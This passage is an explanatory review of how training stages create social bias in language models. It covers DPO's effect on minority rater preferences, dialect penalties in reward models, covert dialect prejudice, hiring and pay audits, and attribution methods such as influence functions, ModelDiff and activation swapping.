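Suppose the starting model gives X and Y equally often, and 70% of raters prefer X. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of X by e^0.85, or about 2.33, so the model gives X 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 4,800, and the model gives X 99.98% of the time.

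This happens because the penalty for dropping Y altogether is small. A model that always gives X gets 0.85 more reward than one that always gives Y. If the model starts out equally likely to give X or Y, the penalty for always giving X is β × log 2, which is 0.69 when β is 1 but only 0.07 when β is 0.1.

| Raters who prefer X | Reward difference | Model gives X, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
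| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

A setting of 0.1 is common in DPO. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best possible solution, so the model may give a minority's answer more often than in the table.

The reward difference is 0.85 whether the 30% who prefer Y are a random mix of people or all belong to one group, because the usual comparison data don't record who made each choice. They also don't record how strongly people feel. If 70 raters from group A chose X but barely cared, and 30 from group B chose Y because they found X insulting, the model would still learn to give X.

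More ratings in the same proportions would give the same reward difference of 0.85. Replacing the raters' choices with a majority vote makes the problem worse, because X then wins every comparison in the data and no finite reward difference is large enough to fit that perfectly.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a stronger penalty, but this weakens everything else the model learns from the comparisons. If 90% of raters reject an abusive answer that the starting model gives half the time, a model trained with β = 1 will still give it 10% of the time.

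*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several other proposals, including MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to serve the least satisfied group instead of the average rater, much as group DRO focuses on the group with the highest loss. If one group prefers answer X and another prefers Y, and each gains one point from its preferred answer and nothing from the other, the worse-off group's average score is highest when the model gives X and Y equally often. But a group of 1% then has as much influence as a group of 99%, and the developer has to decide which differences between people define a group.

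Another proposal is to build models that users can steer towards a particular perspective. This works only if users state their perspective or the system infers it, and inferring it from someone's race or religion is likely to rely on stereotypes. A model could also present several reasonable views in one answer, which suits political questions but not loan applications, where a bank needs a single decision.

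None of these methods can distinguish minority preferences worth preserving from mistakes. If 30% of raters prefer an answer with an arithmetic mistake, the model should learn to stop giving it. But no outside fact shows that raters who are offended by a joke are wrong.

### Feedback from different groups

Ali and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filtering, so some answers were offensive. Each person rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time.

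Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The effects below are averages across the seven models.

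| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences of about three to five percentage points are real but modest compared with the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on all the toxicity ratings together. Agreement about toxicity within each group was also only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

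Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its judgments of emotional awareness may still be closer to some groups' than to others'. The last row therefore doesn't show that Black raters' preferences make a model less considerate. A more direct test of whether a model served a group would be to ask that group to judge the model trained on its own feedback, which Ali and colleagues do not report doing.

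How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference than whose feedback they used.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's choice | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Keeping only unanimous ratings worked worst, partly because few answers had them. But the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, because averaging also leaves just one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping everything. If one person in three finds an answer toxic, a majority vote discards that judgement, whereas an average partly reflects it.

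This is good evidence against majority votes, but it doesn't show that the pooling problem is solved, because the experiment measured how toxic the models were, not whether they still gave the answers a minority preferred.

### Reward models and African American Language

Raters can also prefer one way of speaking to another, and a reward model can learn that preference along with their views on helpfulness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English, and compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for the variety many people regard as standard.

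Researchers started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with the better one marked. A program rewrote the prompts and both answers in African American Language, using ten grammar rules and ten rules for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had helped check the rules. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher, so a model that judged only the content would do equally well on both versions.

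All 17 models did worse on the African American versions, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Drops ranged from one point to seven, and the model with the largest drop got 82% right on the original version.

Some of the new mistakes involved safety. In one pair, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher when the text was in White Mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave out a PIN higher when the text was in African American Language. A language model trained with that reward model could learn to protect private information less reliably for some speakers than for others.

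Mire and colleagues also compared how the reward models scored answers with the same meaning in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the White Mainstream English versions of the RewardBench answers higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

A small difference in reward can have a large effect after training. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to answer in African American Language or White Mainstream English, and the reward model scores every answer in African American Language 0.2 lower. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of such an answer by e^−2, or about 0.14, so the model uses African American Language only 12% of the time. The reward models did tend to favour White Mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language.

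The results were much less clear on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets and their translations. Six reward models scored the White Mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The program's translations may explain some of the contrast with the earlier results. Speakers of the dialect had rated its spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness in earlier tests, so the reward models may have given lower scores to awkward text as well as to dialect. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test, because they came without prompts and reward models normally score answers to prompts.

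The study also doesn't establish where the penalty comes from. It may come from the pretrained language model that developers usually use to build a reward model. African American Language is as rare in other major training collections as in C4, making up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents according to estimates cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). The raters could also be responsible, but most preference datasets contain little information about who they were.

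### Overt and covert prejudice

Preference training can change a model's statements about a group without changing how it treats people who sound like members of that group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, using a method from linguistics in which people judge speakers who say the same thing in different accents or languages. They gave language models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race in the prompts, and looked at which adjectives the models linked to the writers.

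The measure compares the probability of a trait after each version of a text:

Association = average of log(P(trait | African American text) / P(trait | Standard text))

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after one text and 0.1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5's stereotypes were weaker and much more positive than GPT-3's. When the prompt indicated race only through dialect, they were no more favourable than GPT-3's. The researchers argue that people generally know about overt racism and remove it, but are much less aware of prejudice against a dialect. For example, a rater who would reject an insult about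 Black people has nothing obvious to object to in a slightly less generous description of someone who writes in African American English.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They trained one pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, with three preference methods, including DPO and a form of RLHF, on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

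Before training, Llama 3 linked both very good and very bad traits to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Tripling the training time, using other preference datasets or translating the comparisons into African American English did not change it much either. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which also persisted after training. In tests where the two sets of tweets had different meanings, nearly all the models linked less prestigious jobs to African American English.

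Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the associations even harder to change. Llama 3's trait scores changed by an average of 0.175 without this step and 0.053 with it.

Barnhart and colleagues therefore support the finding that preference training leaves covert prejudice in place, but offer weaker support for the finding that it reduces overt prejudice. The overt associations shifted more easily than the covert ones, but when the prompt named African Americans, every model still linked them to unfavourable traits. The models were small and had limited preference training, and a developer that deliberately collected comparisons about dialect might do better.

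The test format can also hide dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning one at a time and in pairs, and found more bias in the paired ratings. A company that checks how its model scores single applications could therefore underestimate the bias when the model ranks applicants.

### Does preference training overcorrect?

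If raters reward answers that avoid prejudice, a model could learn to favour the groups that people expect it to discriminate against. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a pattern that fits this idea. Their program looks for details that change a model's decision but that the model rarely mentions in its written reasoning:

1. A language model reads some applications and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as gender or writing style.
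2. It writes two versions of each application that differ only in that detail.
3. The program checks whether the tested model accepts one version significantly more often.
4. It discards the detail if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers tested models from several companies on job applications, loans and university admissions. Across six models, all 22 gender biases they detected favoured women, and all 21 race or ethnicity biases favoured minorities. In hiring, acceptance rates typically differed by three to five percentage points.

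The 43 results are not independent. The program often tested the same bias in several ways, for example by changing a first name and then by changing pronouns, and Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for four of the gender results in hiring alone. All the applications were for one software engineering job. Still, it is hard to explain by chance why none of the results went in the other direction.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest overcorrection during safety training as a possible explanation, but they did not test it. They say a clean test would compare a pretrained model with a post-trained version that had otherwise identical training data.

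In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that the direction of bias has changed over time. They asked 14 models whether to call back applicants who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

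Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal. But newer models also differ in pretraining data and design, and a single model from 2023 can't show what was typical that year.

Two studies compare pretrained models with their post-trained versions, which is closer to the test Arcuschin and colleagues wanted. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had ten pairs of models choose between applicants in 177 occupations. The résumés stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black applicants by 413%, and the disadvantage for disabled applicants by 152%.

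These percentages are large partly because the starting effects were tiny. The figures imply that the pretrained models chose women about 3% more often than equally qualified men, and the post-trained models about 13% more often. The pretrained models were also close to choosing at random. Post-training made every qualification count roughly three to five times as much, so some of the growth in the effects of gender and race may come from the models choosing less randomly overall. The disability penalty grew less than the weight on qualifications did.

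To find out why disabled applicants did not gain, Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples from OLMo 3's training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. Examples that argued for equal treatment were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. These differences might explain the result, but the examples come from supervised fine-tuning, not preference training.

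*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found much smaller changes in ten other pairs of models. The researchers signalled race and gender through names, and age through graduation dates. On average, post-training raised callback rates by 1.5 percentage points for Black applicants and 1.1 points for women, relative to White applicants and men. Two models accounted for nearly all of the change for race, and one model accounted for about half for gender. The shift against older applicants was larger, at 3.6 points, and appeared in eight of the ten models.

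Bone and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 after each training stage. The table gives the differences in callback rates, in percentage points.

| Checkpoint | Black compared with White | Women compared with men | Older compared with younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +2.0 | +2.6 | −5.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.4 | +2.6 | −10.1 |
| After preference training | −0.2 | +2.3 | −9.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.1 | +2.4 | −9.3 |

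Preference training changed little in this model. The advantage for women existed from the start, and supervised fine-tuning removed the advantage for Black applicants and doubled the penalty for older ones. Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3's stories also found that most of the shift towards female characters happened before preference training. Both results come from one family of models, so preference training could have a larger effect in others.

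Post-training also made the ten models' decisions more alike, mainly because all of them became better at recognising strong applicants. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, it was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. If many employers used such models, an older applicant rejected by one would probably be rejected by the rest.

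The two studies may disagree because one stated people's race and gender and the other only hinted at them. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) tested both approaches on the same yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage. In English, GPT-4o's preference for women was 0.107 on a log-odds scale when the prompt stated the person's gender, but 0.007 when it gave just a name. Its preference for African Americans fell from 0.327 to 0.157. This fits Hofmann and colleagues' finding that post-training has more effect when a prompt explicitly mentions the group.

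If raters do cause overcorrection, their preference data may not show it. Suppose a model trained with β = 0.1 chooses a woman over an equally qualified man 51.5% of the time, a gap of three points. By the pooling formula, this gap could arise if just 50.15% of raters preferred the answer that recommends the woman. Detecting such a small majority would take hundreds of thousands of comparisons. A better test would be to train copies of one supervised model on different sets of preferences and compare their decisions.

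### Audits that point the other way

Models favour women and minorities in some tests but not others. Huijzer and Chen found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and African Americans, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for a model of the same name. They also cite an earlier audit in which GPT-4 discriminated against African American and Moroccan applicants.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six models gave women lower scores when a job advert used assertive, stereotypically masculine language, and gave non-White applicants lower scores when it used coded language of exclusion. Explicit labels for the applicants' identities were the main cause of the lower scores, so stating someone's group doesn't always protect them.

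The results also depend on what the model has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a suitable salary, acting as either a regular or a senior recruiter. The average estimate was 1–3% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

The men's and women's versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues gave 300 résumés identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Where the effect was detectable, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

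*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in one set of tests. The models rated women as more qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. A general bias in favour of women can't explain both results. Preference training might have changed the hiring decisions, where raters can easily recognise discrimination, but left in place an older association between men and higher pay. None of these audits tested the same models on both hiring and pay before and after preference training.

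## How can one tell which stage caused a disparity?

A developer usually discovers a disparity in a finished model, after many choices have shaped it. Few people can afford to retrain a large language model repeatedly, changing one choice each time, so researchers also use cheaper methods, which provide weaker evidence of the cause.

### Comparing checkpoints

If a hiring model's gap is two points before fine-tuning and seven points after, fine-tuning widened that model's gap by five points. The comparison doesn't show whether the new data, the loss function or the learning rate caused the increase.

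Comparing models from before and after a training stage can show what that stage changed only if the later model was trained from the earlier one, and release names can mislead about this. Yahia and colleagues compared the weights of several released versions of OLMo 2 1B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical weights and about 0 for unrelated ones. The post-trained model scored 0.995 against the last checkpoint of mid-training, a short stage between pretraining and post-training, but about 0 against the model released as the base. Anyone who compared the base and post-trained releases could therefore have blamed post-training for differences it didn't cause.

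A test may also not work at every checkpoint. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions, and early checkpoints often give no valid answer or choose the same letter whatever answer it stands for. Stereotyped answers appear about equally often under each letter, so a model that always chooses the same letter gets a bias score near zero. If the score rises later, the model may have become more biased, or it may only have learned to answer questions.

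### Retraining without a stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect by comparing the finished model with one that skipped the stage:

Effect of a stage = result with every stage − result with that stage skipped

Their method estimates the second result without retraining. The developer records every change to the weights during the original run, along with settings such as the learning rate. A program then estimates how removing one stage's changes would have affected the rest of training.

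Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining models with stages skipped. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

They also prove that the possible error grows exponentially with the number of later updates. The method is therefore least reliable for pretraining, the stage many people most want to assess, because pretraining comes first and has the most updates after it.

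In another test, Zhang and colleagues divided the training of a hair-colour classifier into ten stages and looked for those that made it rely on a person's sex. The classifier relied less on sex when they retrained it without the two stages that had increased this reliance most, and more when they instead left out a stage that had reduced it. The method can therefore identify stages worth investigating, but it needs a full record of training, and nobody has shown that it works for very large models.

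Retraining once isn't enough, because chance can change the result. In their data-swapping experiment, Itzhak and colleagues also retrained OLMo and T5 on each model's original fine-tuning data. They then compared each model's biases, averaged over three seeds, with those of the version its developers had released. The correlations were only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the mismatch probably comes from retraining with LoRA and, for T5, from using a much smaller sample of the data. Still, one fine-tuned model doesn't reliably show the biases that its training recipe usually produces.

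### Comparing training procedures with ModelDiff

A developer who retrains a model still has to know which gap to look for. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, developed a way to find differences between two training procedures without guessing them in advance:

1. Train many models with each procedure, each on a random part of the same dataset.
2. For each test picture, estimate how much each training picture affects the models' answer. This gives one list of numbers per procedure, which the program rescales to length 1.
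3. Subtract from the first procedure's list whatever it shares with the second's.
4. Find test pictures whose remaining lists are similar.
5. Look at these pictures, guess what they have in common, and add that feature to other pictures to see whether it changes the models' answers.

The subtraction in the third step is:

Remainder = L₁ − (L₁ · L₂) × L₂

Suppose the dataset has two photographs of spiders, one on a leaf and one on a web. For one test picture, the first procedure's list, L₁, is (0.6, 0.8) and the second's, L₂, is (1, 0). The product L₁ · L₂ is 0.6, so subtracting 0.6 L₂ from L₁ leaves a remainder of (0, 0.8). Only the first procedure's models rely on the photograph with the web.

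Shah and colleagues found this pattern when they compared animal classifiers trained with and without augmentation (cropping and flipping). Augmentation raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. But adding a faint spider web to random pictures raised confidence in "spider" by 11 to 15 percentage points in the models trained with augmentation (the paper's figures vary) and by 1 point in those trained without it. Adding yellow polka dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without it.

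They also trained classifiers on Waterbirds with and without pretraining on ImageNet. A yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 points in models without pretraining and lowered it by 4 points in pretrained ones. A human face in the background lowered that confidence by 1 point in models without pretraining and raised it by 4 points in pretrained ones. Pretraining therefore removed one shortcut and added another, although it raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 89.1%.

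Changing only the learning rate and batch size had a similar effect on classifiers of small photographs. A pattern of rectangles raised the classifiers' confidence in "truck" by 7 points when they were trained with a low learning rate and large batches, and by 2 points when they were trained with a high learning rate and small batches.

This is good causal evidence. Shah and colleagues compared many models per procedure, so a single unusual seed can't explain the differences, and they changed the pictures to confirm that each feature mattered. But the method requires training many models, and someone has to recognise what a group of pictures has in common. All three experiments concern animals and objects, so to find the cause of a disparity between groups of people, a developer would still have to check whether the feature appears more often for one group and changes that group's error rate.

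### Tracing an output to its training data

Other methods try to find the training examples behind a particular answer. An influence function estimates how much the loss on that answer would rise if training had left out one example:

Influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Each *g* is a gradient, and *H* describes the curvature of the total training loss around the final weights. An example gets a high score if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

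Calculating *H* exactly is impractical for a language model, so researchers approximate it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small models similar to GPT-2. They removed from the training data every sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then retrained to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether each method could pick out those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself.

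The experiment didn't cover social bias, which may be harder to trace because a model may pick up a stereotype from small hints in millions of sentences. The experiment required each pattern to come from specific sentences that the researchers could remove. Even for facts, earlier studies that Sindlinger and colleagues cite found that a keyword search could find supporting text better than an influence method.

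*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to fine-tuned models and traces one stereotyped answer to passages in the pretraining data. One example can't show that removing those passages would have changed the answer.

Different attribution methods also measure different things. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between estimating the effect an example would have if developers reshuffled the data and retrained, and estimating the effect it had in the actual run. The two can differ because examples seen late in training usually have more influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, so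 it helps to check a result with more than one method.

### When stereotype preferences form

In the largest study of bias over the course of training, Yahia and colleagues compared more than 780 checkpoints, including models trained with 10 seeds and 25 data mixtures. Most of their tests measured stereotype preference.

In OLMo 2 1B, the share of stereotyped choices rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps (6.82%) of pretraining. The overall share then changed little through pretraining, mid-training and post-training, although some types of bias shifted slightly. Larger OLMo 2 models and Pythia 1B, another openly released model, also began to prefer stereotyped choices early.

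The next table comes from an extra run of OLMo 2 1B with more frequent checkpoints. It shows the percentage of CrowS-Pairs sentences for which the model preferred the stereotype.

| Training step | All pairs | Gender | Religion | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 56.9 | 20.7 | 47.4 |
| 5,000 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 40.5 | 64.7 |
| 20,000 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 71.1 |

At step 0, the weights are random and the model has learned no stereotypes. It still preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs and 21% of the religion pairs, probably because of incidental differences in wording. A score of 50 is therefore not a reliable neutral point for every category. The final religion score is twice its starting value, although it would suggest a preference against stereotypes if 50 were treated as neutral.

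Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes along with other common patterns of word use. To test this, they measured how often words appeared within 40 words of each other in the training data:

Association = log₂(P(both words together) / (P(first word) × P(second word)))

If "Italy" appears near "lazy" twice as often as chance would predict, the association is 1. From this, the researchers subtracted the association between "Italy" and the alternative, "diligent", and compared the difference with the model's preference. From step 2,000 onwards, models tended to prefer the stereotype more often where the training data linked its words more strongly, even after allowing for word frequency and sentence length. This fits the researchers' explanation, but they didn't test it by removing such links from the data and retraining.

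The ten seeds come from Pythia 410M, a smaller model. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores differed by up to 3.94 points between seeds, while scores for physical appearance differed by up to 19.44. That category has only 72 pairs, so a difference of 19.44 points is 14 pairs. If every choice were a separate toss of a slightly weighted coin, the highest and lowest of ten scores would typically differ by about 18 points. Choosing a seed is an unreliable way to reduce bias, because the seed with the score closest to 50 on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, a similar benchmark.

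Models trained on the 25 data mixtures had overall CrowS-Pairs scores from 52.00% to 59.75%. The models had the same design and amount of training, so a difference this large is good evidence that the data mattered. The effects of individual sources were less clear. Removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. On StereoSet, a mixture of two text collections scored 63.49%, higher than either collection alone (60.97% and 61.92%). Yahia and colleagues used only one seed per mixture, so small differences could be chance.

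### Moving activations between models

A model could keep the same bias score after post-training but produce it in a different way. To look for such changes, Yahia and colleagues moved activations, the numbers that a model's layers calculate while processing text, from one model to another. The procedure starts within a single model:

1. Give the model the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". Record the activations and how strongly the model prefers the stereotype.
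2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "Italy", which usually weakens the preference.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one recorded activation put back, and measure how much of the preference returns.

Share restored = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (original preference − noisy preference)

If the preference is 0.30 at first, 0.10 with noise and 0.25 after the repair, the activation restored 0.15 of the 0.20 lost, or 75%. Yahia and colleagues then repaired each post-trained model with activations from its pretrained version, and each pretrained model with activations from its post-trained version. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the swapped activations restored about as much of the preference as the model's own.

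This suggests that post-training kept the internal patterns behind these stereotypes. But post-training had barely changed the models' weights, with similarities between 0.987 and 0.9999 before and after, so the two versions' activations might be interchangeable for many other tasks. The strength of the preferences also changed somewhat. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the test used prewritten sentences rather than the models' replies to instructions.

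Researchers can also look for bias inside a single finished model. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) identified the individual units, or neurons, that contributed most to stereotyped answers. Switching them off reduced BBQ bias scores by 22% to 85% in three post-trained models. The experiment shows which parts of the model contribute to the bias, but not which training stage caused them to.

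### The dialect tax

Bias can also affect how well a model works for its users. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared texts with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, looking for differences at each step from splitting up the text to answering a question.

First, the tokeniser splits text into tokens. It builds its vocabulary from frequent sequences of characters, so it might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into three tokens. Across seven tokenisers, tweets in African American English used an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. Appalachian and Chicano English also tended to use more tokens than Standard American English, but Indian and Singaporean English used fewer.

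To test whether tokenisers cause differences in accuracy, Yang split reasoning problems into single characters before giving them to nine models. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way the tokeniser splits a user's question therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause. But these models were trained on text split in the usual way, so the tokeniser could still have affected what they learned.

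Yang next calculated the gradients for nine pretrained models, which show how training on each problem would change their weights. The gradients for two versions of the same problem had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Standard American English and close to the 0.36 for a problem and a copy with about 15% of its characters deleted. The models also typically gave the correct next token about 43% less probability in African American English.

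Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from. The prediction results show that dialect is less familiar to them. The gradient results are harder to interpret, because a gradient depends on the prediction of every word. Two unrelated problems may produce similar gradients because both are written in the same textbook style, and low similarity doesn't show that a model would learn less.

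The study also tested ten reward models by giving them the same correct answer to both versions of a problem. Eight showed a significant average preference for one dialect, but which dialect depended on the task. On average, they favoured Standard American English by 0.43 for algorithm problems and African American English by 0.14 for planning problems. Mire and colleagues found a more consistent penalty for answers that a program had translated into African American English. Yang changed the dialect of the problem but not of the answer, which may explain the difference.

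Finished models were 3.09 percentage points less accurate on problems in African American English. Random typing errors and translation into other languages reduced accuracy by at most 1.23 points.

Yang concludes that every stage introduces some of the dialect tax, but finding a difference at every stage examined doesn't show that each stage adds to the gap. A shortage of African American English in the pretraining data could both make the dialect harder to predict and affect any reward model built from the pretrained model. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments can't show when the disparities arose.

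### Why studies of post-training disagree

Yahia and colleagues found little overall change after pretraining. In contrast, post-training roughly tripled the odds that OLMo 3's fictional workers were women, and some hiring studies found large changes in which groups models favoured. The studies used different models and measured different things.

| Type of test | What it measures | Change after post-training |
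|---|---|---|
| Sentence likelihood | Which of two given sentences is more probable | Small overall |
| Free writing | Whom the model writes about when the prompt doesn't say | Large in OLMo 3 |
| Decisions | Whether a person's group changes the outcome | Small or large, depending on the study |
| Task accuracy | Whether the model solves the same problem equally well in two dialects | Not measured by Yang |

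Likelihood scores such as CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than the alternative, but ignore the size of the difference. If the stereotyped sentence is five times as probable as the alternative before post-training and twice as probable afterwards, the score doesn't change. These tests also use plain text, while post-training mostly teaches models to respond to instructions. A model may still assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence, because people write such sentences, but avoid the stereotype in its answers.

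A count of female characters in OLMo 3's stories shows a large change, but differences between jobs remained in those stories, and a likelihood test might also reflect them.

Itzhak and colleagues distinguish the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the observed bias in its answers, so a stereotype could form early but affect decisions only later. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports evidence for such a pattern but notes that post-training may instead simply make models more sensitive to anything that resembles an instruction.

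The studies also differ in how well they can show cause. Changing only the data mixture, or swapping the fine-tuning data between models, shows how the data affected the chosen measure. Checkpoint comparisons show when a score changed, and can link the change to a stage if the test stays the same. Yang's measurements of finished models show where a difference exists. A bank that wants to know whether fine-tuning made its loan decisions less fair should compare decisions before and after fine-tuning, because neither sentence scores nor a dialect classifier can show this.

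### When one stage hides or undoes another

The effect of one stage can depend on another. Suppose a company adopts a new data filter and a new loss function, and trains all four combinations.

| | Old loss function | New loss function |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | Gap of 4 points | Gap of 5 points |
| New filter | Gap of 6 points | Gap of 15 points |

Together, the two changes widen the gap by 11 points. On its own, the new filter widens it by 2 points and the new loss function by 1. The other 8 points appear only when both changes are present, so any way of dividing them between the two is a convention. Going back to the old filter would narrow the gap by 10 points, and going back to the old loss function would narrow it by 9. These reductions add up to 19 because each includes the 8 points from the combination.

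A later fix can also hide an earlier problem. When DALL·E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues argue that this made the pictures more diverse without changing the bias in the model. Anyone who tested only the finished product could have missed that bias, and the skewed pictures could have returned if OpenAI had stopped editing the prompts.

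Further training can also weaken a fix. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data undermined a model's safety training, and others in which models gave unsafe answers to questions phrased in the past tense or in less common languages. Taraghi and colleagues found that training chat models on programming exercises lowered their fairness scores, which suggests that protections against bias can also be fragile.

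Correcting one kind of bias may change another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten trained language models and measured bias related to gender, race, religion and profession. Methods aimed at one kind of bias often affected the others, and some badly damaged a model's general language ability.

### Small models and closed training data

Most of the evidence about training stages comes from models far smaller than today's leading systems. Yahia and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion weights, and their experiments with seeds, data mixtures and activation swaps used models of at most about 1.5 billion. Larger models might acquire stereotypes at a different point in training or respond differently to post-training.

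Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on commercial models because companies rarely release the training data, intermediate checkpoints and a full record of training. An auditor who can see only a model's answers can change a name or dialect in the prompt and measure the effect, but can't determine which stage caused it. The company could compare the stages itself, or let an auditor do so by sharing both the pretrained model and its post-trained version.

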